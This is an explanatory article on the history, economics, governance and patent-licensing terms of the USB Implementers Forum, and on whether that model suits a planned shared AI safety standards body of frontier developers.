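# The USB Implementers Forum as a model for a shared AI safety standard

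## What are the USB Implementers Forum and an AI safety standard?

The USB Implementers Forum (USB-IF) is a non-profit corporation that promotes the Universal Serial Bus (USB), the family of plugs, cables and signalling rules that computers, phones and chargers use to exchange data and power. Competing computer firms set up the forum in 1995. Any company that signs an adopters agreement may build to the USB specifications without paying royalties. Most computerised devices now have a USB port.

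By September 2026, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a shared body for AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). All three are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. They compete with one another as the PC makers of 1995 did, so the USB Implementers Forum is a natural model to copy. Whether it would work for AI depends a good deal on what people mean by a "safety standard", which can refer to at least three different things.

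### USB and its forum

Until the mid-1990s, adding a device to a PC was a job for a hobbyist. PCs had a serial port, a parallel port and separate sockets for the keyboard and mouse. More demanding devices, such as scanners, usually needed an expansion board, which the owner had to fit inside the case and configure by trial and error, switching the PC off and on after each attempt. Customers returned more than 30% of the scanners they bought from the retailer CompUSA, which lost money on scanners overall, according to *Universal Serial Bus (USB)*, the engineering association IEEE's account of USB as a historic milestone.

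Intel drafted a single replacement for these ports, and in May 1994 it invited other large firms to its campus in Hillsboro, Oregon, to develop the idea. Compaq, Digital Equipment Corporation, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NEC and Northern Telecom wrote the resulting *Universal Serial Bus Specification*, dated 15 January 1996. Nine months earlier, Slater had named the same seven companies in *Universal Serial Bus to Simplify PC I/O* (1995) and explained that the group had stayed small to speed up the drafting.

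The seven companies started the forum later in 1995, while they were still writing the specification, according to Rosch's *Universal Serial Bus*. USB made little progress at first. Intel's first chip with a USB controller had a bug and the Windows 95 drivers were unreliable, according to heise's *30 years of USB 1.0*. That changed in 1998, when Windows 98 arrived with better support and Apple put USB sockets on the iMac in place of its own keyboard and mouse connectors. Apple was not one of the seven, and it had a much faster connector of its own, FireWire. In 2006, manufacturers shipped more than two billion USB devices.

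The forum is a small organisation. It has more than 1,000 member companies, each paying US$5,000 a year, according to USB-IF's *Members*. Intel's *Setting the Industry Standard*, an older, undated page, puts the number at just over 750. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Usb Implementers Forum Inc* show revenue of $5.43 million in 2024 and spending of $5.21 million. Dues from a thousand members would come to $5 million, so they probably supply most of the income. The president, Jeff Ravencraft, earned $266,009 and was the only paid officer or director.

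US tax law treats the USB-IF as a business league, the category for chambers of commerce and trade associations, which exist to improve conditions in a line of business. Its activities fit that category and are mostly support and publicity, with very little enforcement. It lists compliance workshops, test development, developer conferences, and marketing that includes training shop staff.

### Specifications, standards, certificates and laws

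People use the words "specification", "standard", "certificate" and "law" loosely, but for USB the four are fairly easy to tell apart. A specification is a technical document from which an engineer can build something. It becomes a standard, in the formal sense, when a recognised body approves it for common and voluntary use. In everyday speech, USB was "a standard" long before that because everyone used it. A certificate is somebody's confirmation, usually after testing, that a particular product conforms. Of the four, only a law binds a company whether or not it has agreed to anything.

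The European Union's common charger rules involve all four. USB-IF (2024) describes the sequence in a press release. The forum contributed its core specifications to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), an international standards organisation, which adopted them as the IEC 62680 series of standards. In 2022 the EU approved a directive requiring manufacturers to use this charging technology on phones and other portable devices from around the start of 2025, and on laptops from 2026. The forum then launched a testing programme for manufacturers that need to show that their products conform. An independent laboratory tests the product, the forum reviews the results, and the manufacturer receives documents to show the EU.

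Full USB certification requires more than those papers. A product must also pass tests of data performance, reliability and interoperability, and only then may its maker use the Certified USB logo. A phone can therefore be legal in Europe without qualifying for the logo. USB dominated the market well before the directive, so the directive cannot explain its success. Ravencraft also pointed out that the mandate covers "only a portion of the entire USB specifications".

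World trade rules also distinguish voluntary standards from mandatory technical regulations. But according to an encyclopedia article on the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, producers often have no practical choice about following a voluntary standard either. For example, no law stopped a computer mouse maker in 2005 from inventing a new plug, but customers' computers would have had no port for it.

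### Consortia and formal standards organisations

The USB-IF is a consortium, a standards group that companies founded and run. The IEC is one of the national and international standards organisations, whose authority rests largely on their procedures. NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, cites the official American definition of a "voluntary consensus standard", which comes from the White House budget office's *Circular A-119*. The process that produces such a standard must have openness, balance, due process, a route of appeal and consensus. Roughly, this means that anyone with a stake can take part, no single interest dominates, and objectors get a proper hearing. The circular also encourages federal agencies to use an existing private standard, instead of writing their own, wherever it would meet the government's objective.

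Consortia tend to fall short on some of these points, often on purpose. The seven companies behind USB kept their group small for speed, not balance. USB gained formal standing later, through the IEC, once the technology worked. An AI consortium could follow the same path, but it would then have written its rules before most of the affected parties had a say in them. This is a more serious problem for a safety rule than for a plug, because a safety rule also affects people who will never buy the product.

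The label can also matter in court, and a group of rivals cannot assume that calling itself a standards body makes it one in law. Contreras (2019) describes a competition lawsuit that NSS, a testing firm, brought against the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a group in which security companies set standards for testing anti-virus software. AMTSO and one of its main members, Symantec, replied that a 2004 statute protects standards organisations from "per se" liability, under which a court condemns an agreement without weighing its effects. The US Department of Justice intervened in June 2019 and argued that the court should not dismiss the claim yet, because whether AMTSO met the statute's definition, which contains the same five attributes, was an open question of fact.

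### Compatibility standards and safety standards

The most important distinction here is between compatibility standards, which make products from different companies work together, and minimum-quality or safety standards, which protect the user or a third party who had no part in the purchase.

One difference between compatibility and safety standards is who suffers when a company ignores them. If a manufacturer sells a keyboard with the wrong plug, the customer returns it and the manufacturer loses the sale. A firework with too much powder works very well and may even sell better than a weaker one, and the person it injures may be a neighbour. Companies therefore largely follow compatibility standards out of self-interest, but safety standards need outside pressure from a regulator, an insurer, a court or a retailer that refuses to stock the product.

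Official classifications roughly reflect the difference. The directory entry *USB Implementers Forum (USB-IF)* (2015), on a website about standards consortia, lists the forum under hardware, interoperability, and promotional and trade associations. ProPublica's *American Fireworks Standards Laboratory Inc* lists the laboratory under a charitable tax category that includes testing for public safety, and donations to it are tax-deductible. A tax category doesn't show how well an organisation works, but these two were plainly set up for different purposes.

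USB also involves some safety risk, because its cables carry power. They carried 2.5 watts at first and up to 100 watts under the 2014 specifications, and a badly made cable at that level can damage equipment. Charging also provides an early example of companies departing from the shared standard when it was commercially useful. According to IEEE, phone companies competing on charging speed began around 2012 to adopt proprietary techniques that exceeded USB's limit of 5 volts and 1.5 amps, and products stopped working together reliably. The remedy was to allow far more power in the 2014 specifications and, in a 2017 revision, to add modes aimed at the newer fast-charging methods.

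That outcome was good for a connector, since everyone wanted faster charging and the new specification delivered it in an orderly way. But if AI companies exceeded an agreed safety limit under competitive pressure and their standards body responded by relaxing it, the companies would again share a standard, while the people the old limit protected would lose that protection.

Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, sees AI standards mainly as enabling infrastructure rather than as safety measures. He argues that AI increasingly reaches users through a chain of companies, with different companies supplying data, training the model, and adapting and deploying it. On his view, standards settle who is responsible for what and how the parts fit together, and reduced risk should follow in many cases as a side effect. This applies the USB approach to AI, and it is persuasive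 when the harm is a malfunction. A hospital and its software supplier, for example, both lose when a model misreads the format of a patient's records. The argument is much less persuasive when the harm falls on outsiders. A model that helps a criminal write malware has not malfunctioned at any link in the chain, and better interfaces would not prevent that harm.

### Three kinds of AI safety standard

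Even a standard that is squarely about safety can ask very different things of a company.

In a *test-method standard*, companies agree on how to measure or report something but set no pass mark. Suppose two developers each publish how often their model breaks into a simulated computer network. The figures are hard to compare if one model had a single attempt and the other had a hundred. A shared method would fix the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and how the score is reported. Each developer would still decide how to respond to a bad result.

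A *process standard* commits companies to certain actions. They might agree to have a qualified outside auditor examine their safety work once a year, or to report every serious incident within a set number of days. Process standards can be hard to distinguish from test-method standards. For example, a common form for incident reports is a test-method standard, while the duty to fill it in and send it is a process standard. Like a test method, a process standard lets a developer release whatever it has built, as long as it has taken the required steps.

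A *limit standard* takes away some of that freedom. Companies agree not to train or release a model that crosses a stated line, or at least to wait. For instance, they might agree to hold back any model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen until they have safeguards that withstand determined attempts to get around them. Yoo's list of what an AI standard should contain includes validation methods, which belong in the first of these categories, and acceptable levels of risk, which come closest to the third. He would set those levels by comparison with what happens without the AI, since requiring zero risk would rule out nearly everything.

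The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning seems to cover the first two kinds. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Limits are not among the listed subjects, and the companies have not said what enforcement powers the body would have. They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. These reports describe an unfinished plan, so limits could still be added.

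The USB comparison may well hold for one of these kinds of standard and fail for another. A shared test method is in some ways like a shared plug, because it becomes more useful to each company as others adopt it, and it costs fairly little to follow. A limit can be very valuable to everybody else while bringing little benefit to the company that keeps it, and it is hardest to keep when a model is finished, customers are waiting and a rival is about to release. Process standards fall somewhere in between, depending largely on how expensive the process is and what an auditor may do with an unwelcome finding.

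USB's founders had to persuade their competitors to use the same connector, which mostly served each company's own interest once enough others were using it, so they never had to ask for that kind of restraint. The question for AI is whether a specification that rivals write together, a free licence and a small membership body to run the tests could also produce safety rules that those rivals follow even when doing so hurts their business.

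## Why did rival computer firms share one connector and charge nothing for it?

The seven companies that wrote the USB specification made their money from processors, PCs, operating systems and telephone equipment, not connectors. Customers had more reason to buy the companies' products if plugging things into a PC was easy. Economists call two products complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. The connector was a complement to everything the companies sold, so they had more to gain from making it cheap and universal than from charging for it.

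### What each founder stood to gain

Intel stood to gain the most from USB. It was the leading supplier of PC processors, and also of motherboards and chipsets (the chips that link a processor to the rest of the machine) for its Pentium line. Slater reported in 1995 that Intel wanted to remove the electronics from modems and video-capture devices and have the PC's main processor do the work. USB suited this plan, and simple, cheap peripherals would then create demand for faster processors.

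The PC makers (Compaq, Digital, IBM and NEC) got a useful feature for almost nothing. Once Intel's chipsets contained the USB logic, the only extra cost was a 35-cent connector, according to *Don't be fooled by fast CPUs*, an October 1995 article in BYTE magazine. In return, they could hope for fewer calls from customers who couldn't get a scanner to work. To keep the cost that low, Intel had to sell its next chipset at the same price as the last one, so its engineers could use at most 10,000 logic gates for USB, according to the company's own history, *Two decades of "plug and play"*.

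Microsoft had two interests in USB. As the maker of Windows, it gained from standard device classes, which let one built-in driver serve every mouse or every keyboard. As the world's leading supplier of mice, it also wanted to keep the cost of each mouse low. Jim Pappas, who managed the USB effort at Intel, asked for a speed of at least 5 megabits per second (Mbps). The engineering manager of Microsoft's mouse team told him that the mouse would then need a shielded cable, adding 24 cents to its cost, which Microsoft would not accept. The designers responded by adding a slow mode of 1.5 Mbps for cheap devices, alongside the full speed of 12 Mbps.

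Northern Telecom sold telephone equipment, as did NEC alongside its computer business. In 1995 many in the industry expected computing and telephony to merge, and the first USB specification listed connecting the PC to the telephone as one of its three motivations.

A royalty would have worked against all of these interests. By April 1995 Microsoft, Intel and Compaq had signed an agreement not to assert their patents against USB products, and other companies could benefit by making the same promise. The founders also had the example of I²C, a Philips design for linking chips. Pappas has said that its licence fees kept it from spreading further, and Peddie, in *How Philips caused the development of USB 31 years ago*, argues that those fees indirectly spurred USB's development.

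Intel planned to offer other firms the logic design for a basic USB peripheral at little or no cost, but not the design for the host side, the part inside the PC. This makes commercial sense because Intel's chipsets became more valuable when other companies made peripherals, but had to compete with any chipsets those companies made. The later quarrels over USB were mostly about the host side.

### Network effects and the coordination game

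A connector has a *network effect*, meaning that its value to each user depends on how many others use it. As more PCs had USB ports, manufacturers had more reason to make USB devices, and as more devices appeared, PC makers had more reason to fit the ports. But a new connector can fail to catch on because neither group wants to move first. The founders worried that a connector for only one kind of device would never reach critical mass, which was one reason they rejected two existing designs, Philips's Access.bus for keyboards and mice and Apple's GeoPort for telecoms.

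Intel broke the deadlock from the PC side by putting USB into all its new chipsets from early 1996, whether or not buyers had a use for it yet. By January 1997 a dozen vendors were offering chips for USB peripherals and hubs, generally at $5 to $7, even though Microsoft's software support still lagged, as Turley reported in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report. About half the PCs sold in 1997 had USB, and by July 1998 nearly every computer on the market did, according to Electronic Design's *Connecting With the New Universal Serial Bus* (1998). Intel also tried to persuade device makers. Pappas went to Japan with a slide showing that photos took about two hours to upload through a camera's serial port and would take about 12 minutes over USB. About a year later, the Japanese camera makers began selling USB models.

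A simple game shows why such an agreement tends to hold. Suppose two firms must each choose connector A or connector B. Firm 1 prefers A because it has already put engineering work into it, and Firm 2 prefers B for the same reason. The numbers below are invented profits, with Firm 1's first in each pair.

| | Firm 2 chooses A | Firm 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 chooses A** | 10, 8 | 3, 3 |
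| **Firm 1 chooses B** | 3, 3 | 8, 10 |

The firms have reason to disagree, because each earns 2 more if its own favourite wins. But if they settle on A and Firm 2 then switches to B alone, its profit falls from 8 to 3. If Firm 1 switches alone, its profit falls from 10 to 3. The same is true in reverse if they settle on B. Game theorists call each outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its choice alone, so nobody has to police the agreement.

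The game also shows why rivals would meet. Suppose they can't talk and each has to guess the other's choice. If Firm 2 picks A with probability *q*, Firm 1 expects 10*q* + 3(1 − *q*) from choosing A and 3*q* + 8(1 − *q*) from choosing B. These are equal when *q* is 5/12. By symmetry, in the equilibrium where both firms are guessing, each picks its own favourite with probability 7/12. Their choices then match slightly less than half the time, and each firm expects about 5.9. That is less than the 8 it would get by accepting the other's favourite, so even a firm that expects to lose the argument should want to meet.

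Royalties make agreement harder. If Firm 1 owns A and charges Firm 2 a royalty of 2, the profits from agreeing on A become 12 and 6. Firm 2 now loses 4 by accepting A instead of B, rather than 2, so it will fight harder for B. Firm 1 could also raise the royalty later. Once both firms have built their products around A, it could charge almost 5 before Firm 2 would do better by leaving. A firm that foresees this will want the royalty fixed in advance, and a promise to charge nothing is simple to write down and hard to evade.

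The real firms were less evenly matched than the two in the table. If Firm 1 can publicly commit to A first, Firm 2's best reply is to follow, since it then gets 8 instead of 3. Intel was in roughly Firm 1's position. Slater thought Intel's leadership would make it hard for other chipset makers to leave USB out, and that they might have to copy Intel's version wherever the specification had gaps. The other firms got a free standard, but it was largely the one Intel wanted.

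### The fights over the host controller

The USB specification defined how a PC and a device communicate over the cable, but not how the operating system communicates with the *host controller*, the circuit inside the PC that runs the connection. The founders split over the second interface. Intel published one design, the Universal Host Controller Interface (UHCI), while Compaq and Microsoft joined the chip maker National Semiconductor to publish another, the Open Host Controller Interface (OHCI).

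Devices worked with either design, so customers had little reason to notice the difference. UHCI hardware was simpler and cheaper but needed a more complex driver, according to the documentation for Linux's USB software. That suited Intel, which sold the hardware, better than Microsoft, which had to write drivers. The legal terms also differed. Intel's *Universal Host Controller Interface (UHCI) Design Guide* (1996) gave readers a licence to copy the document for internal use only. In the rival *Open Host Controller Interface Specification for USB* (1999), Compaq, Microsoft and National Semiconductor promised not to sue anyone who implemented the design and promised the same in return. Turley reported that every chip vendor except Intel had adopted OHCI by January 1997.

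Neither side had enough leverage to impose its controller design. Intel dominated chipsets, but Microsoft controlled Windows and had the other chip makers behind it. Microsoft supported both designs, and operating-system makers had to write software for two kinds of controller. The firms had agreed on the part of USB where a mismatch would have driven customers away, but not on the controller, where a mismatch was only a nuisance.

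The rival firms converged on a single design for USB 2.0. According to Singer's *Intel Helping 'Plug-and-Play' Royalty-Free* (2002), Intel conceded that having two designs had made software support harder, and it wrote one new interface, EHCI, with Compaq, Microsoft, NEC and others contributing. More than 30 companies had signed up by April 2002. The arrangement made Intel the author of a design that its rivals could use without paying, although anyone implementing it still needs a licence from Intel, according to the company's *EHCI Specification* page.

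The same question caused a more public row over USB 3.0. HP, Intel, Microsoft, NEC, NXP and Texas Instruments led the work on the specification. AMD and Nvidia, which competed with Intel in chipsets, were among more than 180 other companies helping to finish it. But Intel was developing the host controller design itself, and in June 2008 its competitors complained that they couldn't get it. A source close to AMD said Intel was withholding the design from any company that competed with it in processors and chipsets, according to a CNET report relayed by TechPowerUp (2008). Nvidia's director of public relations made much the same accusation on the record in Redmond Channel Partner's *Intel Holding Back USB 3.0 Spec, Says Nvidia* (2008). AMD, Nvidia, SiS and VIA were preparing to write their own controller design.

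Intel replied that its critics were confusing the USB 3.0 specification, which belonged to the group, with the controller design, which was Intel's own work. In CDRinfo's *Intel Talks USB 3.0*, Intel's Nick Knupffer compared the design to a "Dummies Guide" for building a USB 3.0 chip and said Intel was investing heavily in it and would release it royalty-free in the second half of the year. An anonymous Intel source told CNET the rivals had previously let Intel do the work and then enjoyed the results.

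Intel's complaint about free-riding was reasonable, but Intel had already promised to charge nothing, so the dispute was probably more about time than money. Even with a free licence, a chipset maker that receives the design six months after Intel's own engineers may well ship six months after Intel.

The row ended within about two months. That August, Intel (2008) announced that companies working on USB 3.0 could have a draft of the controller design, called xHCI, without royalties if they signed an agreement. AMD, Dell, Microsoft and NEC endorsed it. Nvidia appeared to support it too, according to *Intel releases USB 3.0 host controller draft specs* (Smalley, 2008). The USB 3.0 specification followed in November.

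Intel was in the stronger position throughout, because its design was well under way and its rivals would have had to start late. Their threat still gave them some leverage, since a second design would have brought back the problem Intel had set out to fix in USB 2.0. It's hard to say whether the threat hurried Intel, because it had already promised to release the design around that time.

### How far do royalties explain FireWire's defeat?

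Apple's FireWire, formally IEEE 1394, was several years older than USB and ran at 100 Mbps in 1995, when the target for USB was 12. Its owners charged for it, and people often cite that as the reason it lost to USB.

Apple first asked each FireWire licensee for a single payment of $50,000, however many devices it developed, according to AppleInsider's *Apple was both best friend & worst enemy of FireWire*. After Steve Jobs returned to the company, it switched to $1 per port. That price drove some firms away from the 1394 Trade Association, which had 170 members, according to StorageNewsletter's *History (1999): Apple Demands Royalties for IEEE 1394 or FireWire* (2022). By November 1999, Apple and ten other companies had replaced the per-port fee with a joint licence for their patents, at 25 cents per system regardless of the number of ports. Two of USB's founders, Intel and Compaq, were among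 the eleven licensors.

Apple's $1 royalty cannot explain why keyboards and mice went to USB. Apple introduced the fee at about the time it released the Blue and White G3 computer in January 1999, when nearly every new PC already had a USB port.

Cost explains that part much better. FireWire let devices communicate directly, without going through a PC, so each one needed a capable controller. USB put most of the complexity in the PC. Ajay Bhatt, one of its inventors at Intel, recalled in CIO's *Happy birthday USB* that the connector had to suit devices with "25-cent silicon". In Slater's 1995 comparison, a USB peripheral needed 1,500 to 2,000 logic gates and a FireWire peripheral 5,000 to 7,000. Texas Instruments was selling its FireWire chip for about $25 at the time, and optimists hoped for $5 to $10 in high volume. Even for a $5 chip, the later royalty of 25 cents would have equaled only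 5% of the price. A company that would not spend 24 cents on shielding a mouse cable would not have put a FireWire chip in the mouse, even without a royalty.

Scanners, printers and disk drives are a harder case, because they could use the extra speed and their buyers could bear a higher price. FireWire was much faster than USB until April 2000, when the release of USB 2.0 raised USB's top speed to 480 Mbps. Slater (1999), written during that version's development, did not expect it to be mature until some time in 2001. FireWire was therefore the faster option for several years, but few PCs had a port for it.

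Intel had promised to build FireWire into its chipsets, according to AppleInsider, but it backed USB 2.0 instead. Slater believed that this decided the outcome, and that FireWire would have become the natural interface for these devices if Intel had included it. If so, whether royalties held FireWire back depends on why Intel left it out.

Intel said that PC makers were unwilling to pay for a FireWire interface but would easily accept a faster version of the port they already had. Slater suspected other motives too. Intel disliked the idea of PC makers owing Apple a royalty on every machine, even at 25 cents. It also had strong influence over the hand-picked group that developed USB, while FireWire evolved through the slow procedures of the IEEE, which no company controlled. And Intel had little reason to welcome a connector that let a camera and a printer work together without a PC.

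On this evidence, royalties probably contributed to FireWire's failure to become the standard PC connector, mainly by giving Intel one more reason to prefer its own project. At 25 cents per PC, the royalties on a hundred million PCs would have been $25 million, which is a lot of money to give competitors but very little per machine. Intel might have made the same decision even with no royalty, because it wanted control. FireWire became the standard connector on digital camcorders while its owners were charging for it, so a fee evidently did not prevent adoption where the technology suited the product and the product was expensive enough to absorb the cost.

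### Why Intel gave Thunderbolt away

Intel was later in a position like Apple's, with a fast connection of its own, Thunderbolt, that it charged other companies to use. By 2017 the third version had spread slowly outside Intel's and Apple's own products, according to bit-tech's *Intel doubles down on Thunderbolt 3, cans licensing fees*. Intel announced that it would drop the fees and publish the protocol the following year under a royalty-free licence. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Brings Thunderbolt To The CPU, Gives It Away* reported that Intel hoped other chip makers would then build compatible chips.

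Intel released the Thunderbolt protocol in March 2019, somewhat later than planned, and did more than license it for free. It contributed the protocol to the companies that develop the USB specifications, and they based the next version, USB4, on it. According to the USB Promoter Group (2019), USB4 doubled USB's bandwidth to as much as 40 gigabits per second and worked with existing Thunderbolt 3 devices. Apple, which had stayed out of the original seven companies, was by then a member of the group.

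Nobody could force Intel to share Thunderbolt, but its rivals had leverage because they could keep ignoring it, as most had been doing. By contributing the technology, Intel gave up the prospect of royalties, but its design became the foundation of USB and it kept the Thunderbolt trademark. *USB4 specification unveiled, featuring Intel Thunderbolt 3* (Shi, 2019) reports that Intel was also about to build Thunderbolt 3 into its next generation of processors. Every compatible device made by another company would therefore make Intel's chips more valuable. A company with only the connection to sell would have had much less reason to give it away.

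## Who controls the USB specification, and what does an adopter sign?

Seven companies control the core USB specifications: Apple, HP, Intel, Microsoft, Renesas, STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments. These companies, called the Promoters, have signed the USB promoters agreement, and they adopt and publish each new version. Of the seven companies that wrote the first specification, only Intel and Microsoft are still Promoters under their own names. Any other company can become an Adopter by signing a contract with the Promoters. The contract lets the Adopter use some of the Promoters' patents for free and commits it to share its own on the same terms.

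The copyright notice on the current USB Type-C connector specification lists the seven Promoters as owners of the text, while the USB Implementers Forum (USB-IF) owns the trademarks. The IEC reprints the notice in *Universal Serial Bus interfaces for data and power* (2026). This division fits USB-IF's description of itself as a support organisation founded by the companies that developed USB. Even so, people often credit the forum with developing the specifications, as the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit did in a ruling on a patent dispute, *Lotes Co., Ltd. v. Hon Hai Precision Industry Co* (2014).

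### Promoters, contributors and members

A company can take part in USB in several ways, and each has its own entry requirement.

| Group | How a company gets in | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters | Signs the promoters agreement | Adopt and publish the core specifications; appoint the forum's directors |
| Contributors | Joins the forum and signs a contributor agreement | Read drafts of a core specification and comment on them |
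| Members | Pay US$5,000 a year | Join device working groups and attend test workshops |
| Adopters | Sign an adopters agreement, with no fee | Make conforming products under the free patent licence |

These groups overlap, but no company has to belong to all of them. A manufacturer can sign the adopters agreement without joining the forum, and it can pay the forum's dues for years without signing.

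The forum has about 996 members, but only the Promoters vote. Its tax return for 2024, reproduced in Siviq's *Usb Implementers Forum Inc C/O Vital Technical Marketing Inc*, divides the membership into "promoter members", which are the same seven companies, and "participant members". Each promoter member may hold one seat on the board, which must be filled by its own employee or someone it has appointed.

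Nine people held the seven seats during 2024. The chair, Abdul Rahman Ismail, was also the chief technology officer. In 2019, as an Intel employee, he had collected the signed USB4 agreements. Isaac Lagnado was vice-president and secretary. Gerard Mas and Dave Conroy were directors throughout the year, and the Type-C specification lists Conroy among Apple's engineers. Philip Leung and Kiichi Muto each served as treasurer for part of the year, and Matt Chung, Anwar Sadat and Kiran Shastry were directors for part of it.

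The board oversees an organisation with no employees. VTM Group, a management company, runs the forum day to day and received $1.18 million in 2024, according to Siviq. SpecWerkz, a consultancy that develops tests, received $1.5 million, more than any other contractor. Brad Saunders of SpecWerkz edited the current Type-C specification, and tax filings on ProPublica show that he chaired the forum until 2023. A few people evidently do much of the continuing work, whichever of the legal bodies they are working for at the time.

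Members pay US$5,000 and get mostly practical help: free test workshops, a free vendor ID (the number that identifies a manufacturer's devices to a computer), a waived logo fee, a listing among USB-IF's contacts and discounts on conferences. This could be good value for a company about to launch its first USB product, but membership gives it little influence over the core specification.

Contributors have somewhat more influence. When the Promoters were drafting USB 3.0, a company that wanted to see the draft had to be a member in good standing and sign a contributor agreement, according to Intel's *SuperSpeed USB 3.0 Promoter Group Enlists Contributors for First Industry-Wide Specification Review*. It could then send in comments. The Type-C specification has about eight pages of contributors from many companies, including 41 people from Apple, 23 from the manufacturer Foxconn and 11 from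 AMD, one of Intel's main competitors. The list covers everyone who took part since the first release in 2014. That many engineers can surely shape a document, even though the Promoters decide what goes into it.

Ordinary members have the most say over the supplementary specifications for device classes, such as mice or headsets. According to USB-IF, its Device Working Group oversees these specifications and is open to all members in good standing. To help write one, a member must first have a company officer sign an intellectual property agreement for that specification.

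The legal arrangement for device classes is also different. Under USB-IF's *Device Class Specification Adopters Agreement*, written for the audio class, an Adopter contracts with the forum instead of the Promoters, and the forum's board approves the specification. But the seven Promoters appoint the board, so they have the final decision in both cases.

### What the licence covers

The main contract is USB-IF's seven-page *USB4 Adopters Agreement* (2019). Its central promise is that the Promoters will license certain patents to the Adopter, worldwide and without royalties, so that the Adopter can make and sell USB4 products. The agreement's definitions narrow this promise considerably.

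*Scope*, the first important definition, covers the protocols, electrical signals, connectors, cabling, firmware descriptors and driver architectures that a specification sets out in detail, and only where their sole purpose is to let products connect and communicate. It excludes the technology needed to make a product, such as chip manufacturing, compilers and operating systems. It also excludes other groups' standards, even when the USB specification refers to them. For example, the maker of a USB4 port that also carries DisplayPort video may need separate rights from whoever owns the DisplayPort patents.

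*Necessary Claims* are the patent claims that a company would infringe by implementing what is in Scope, and for which there is "no commercially reasonable non-infringing alternative". A patent ends with a numbered list of claims, each of which defines something that others may not make, use or sell without permission. If engineers could avoid infringing a claim at an acceptable cost, the claim isn't Necessary and its owner may charge for it.

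This test applies to each claim of a patent separately. Suppose a patent's first claim covers an arrangement of contacts that the specification requires, and its fourth covers a spring that makes the plug last longer. The owner has to license the first claim for free but can charge for the fourth. The owner can also withhold a claim if licensing it would require consent from, or payment to, a third party. But the definition includes patents that a company obtains in the future, so an Adopter can't sign today, patent an unavoidable part of USB4 next year, and collect royalties from other Adopters.

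The licence covers only the *Compliant Portion* of a product, meaning the hardware or software that implements the specification, and only to the extent that it conforms. A laptop maker's licence would cover its USB4 port, but not the screen, the battery, or any feature of the port that departs from the specification.

An Adopter also receives a copyright licence, which lets it copy the specification as far as using the patent licence requires. The copyright licence is perpetual and free but doesn't cover publishing an altered version. According to the notice that USB-IF attaches to its specifications, companies that haven't signed may use the text only to evaluate whether to implement it. The notice also forbids using the text to write patent applications aimed at USB products.

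An Adopter also gets no assurance that the licence covers every patent it needs. The Promoters provide the specification "as is" and disclaim all warranties, including any warranty that a conforming product infringes nobody's patents. Each side also gives up claims against the other for lost profits and for the cost of buying substitute goods. If a patent owner broke its promise and an Adopter had to stop selling for six months, the Adopter would have trouble recovering the profits it lost under this contract.

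### Reciprocity, deadlines and withdrawal

In return, the Adopter promises to license its Necessary Claims on the same royalty-free terms to the Promoters and all other Adopters. Any Promoter or Adopter can refuse to license a company that won't license it back.

Under the USB arrangement, each company signs one standard document, which saves a great deal of negotiation. If 100 companies each had to reach a patent agreement with every other, they would need 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 agreements. However, the parties only promise that they "will grant" a licence, so a cautious manufacturer may still want a signed licence from a particular patent owner.

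It is also a little unclear how one Adopter would enforce another's promise, since each has a contract only with the Promoters. The device-class agreement names every Adopter as a beneficiary who can rely on the contract. The USB4 agreement has no such clause, so an Adopter would presumably have to persuade a New York court that the promise was meant for its benefit.

An Adopter could try to evade its obligations by moving a patent to a company that hasn't signed, so USB-IF's agreement forbids an Adopter or its affiliates to transfer Necessary Claims, or license them exclusively to someone else, "for the purpose of circumventing" those obligations. The signer also confirms that it hasn't already done so. The weakness of this rule is that it depends on the company's purpose. A company that sells a thousand patents while closing a division can say that it needed the money, which may well be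 true. The agreement also doesn't expressly require the buyer to take on the seller's promise.

A company has to sign within its *Adoption Period*, which ends on the latest of three dates: one year after the specification's public release, one year after the company's first sale of a product with a Compliant Portion, or a date that at least two-thirds of the Promoters (five of the seven) have voted for. Because the latest date counts, a vote can extend the period but can't shorten it.

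The deadline gives newcomers plenty of time. A company that first sells a USB4 product in March 2027 has until March 2028 to sign, even though the Promoters published the original USB4 specification in 2019. The deadline mainly affects companies that have been selling for a while without signing. They can't wait until another company sues them and only then offer their own patents in return for protection.

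An Adopter can leave at any time on 21 days' notice, but it keeps its existing obligations and the corresponding rights for every version it has already accepted. For example, an Adopter might receive notice on 1 March that the Promoters have adopted an update. If it gives notice of withdrawal on 10 March, it neither gives nor receives any licence for the update, and the licences for the earlier version continue in both directions. If it waits until 10 April, it has to license its patents for the update as well.

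This seems a sensible balance. The Promoters can't force a company to give away patents on technology it has had no chance to examine, and the company isn't able to encourage others to build around its patents and then withdraw the licence. But three weeks is a short time to check a long specification against a large patent portfolio, and big firms with patent departments will find it easier than small ones.

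### Four firms and one patent

Suppose firms A, B, C and D make docking stations for laptops, and A owns a patent on a signalling step that USB4 requires. A wants to charge 50 cents for each dock that uses it. B, C and D each sell two million docks a year.

Firm A has signed the adopters agreement, so it must license the patent to any Promoter or Adopter that asks, and it may not avoid this by transferring the patent to a friendly company. It gives up $1 million a year from B alone. In exchange, A can make its own docks without paying for the Necessary Claims of the Promoters and all the other Adopters. Those licences could easily be worth more than what A gives up, but its main risk is that they turn out to be worth less.

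If A made no products and earned its income from royalties, it would gain nothing by signing. It could refuse and demand 50 cents per dock from B, C and D.

Firm B signs the agreement and conforms to the specification. It pays nothing to A, the Promoters or any other Adopter for their Necessary Claims. It still risks a demand from a patent owner that never signed, or from an Adopter that says its patent claim was avoidable and therefore not Necessary. The Promoters haven't promised to compensate B in either case.

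Companies that own patents but make no products are a real danger. Fundamental Innovation Systems International acquired charging patents from BlackBerry and asserted them against LG, Samsung and Huawei, which became licensees, according to MacRumors' *Apple Preemptively Sues 'Patent Troll' to Address Threats Over USB-Related Power Patents* (2019). Apple expected to be the next target and asked a California court to declare that it had not infringed. Apple is one of the Promoters that control the specification, but that did not protect it from having to go to court over USB charging.

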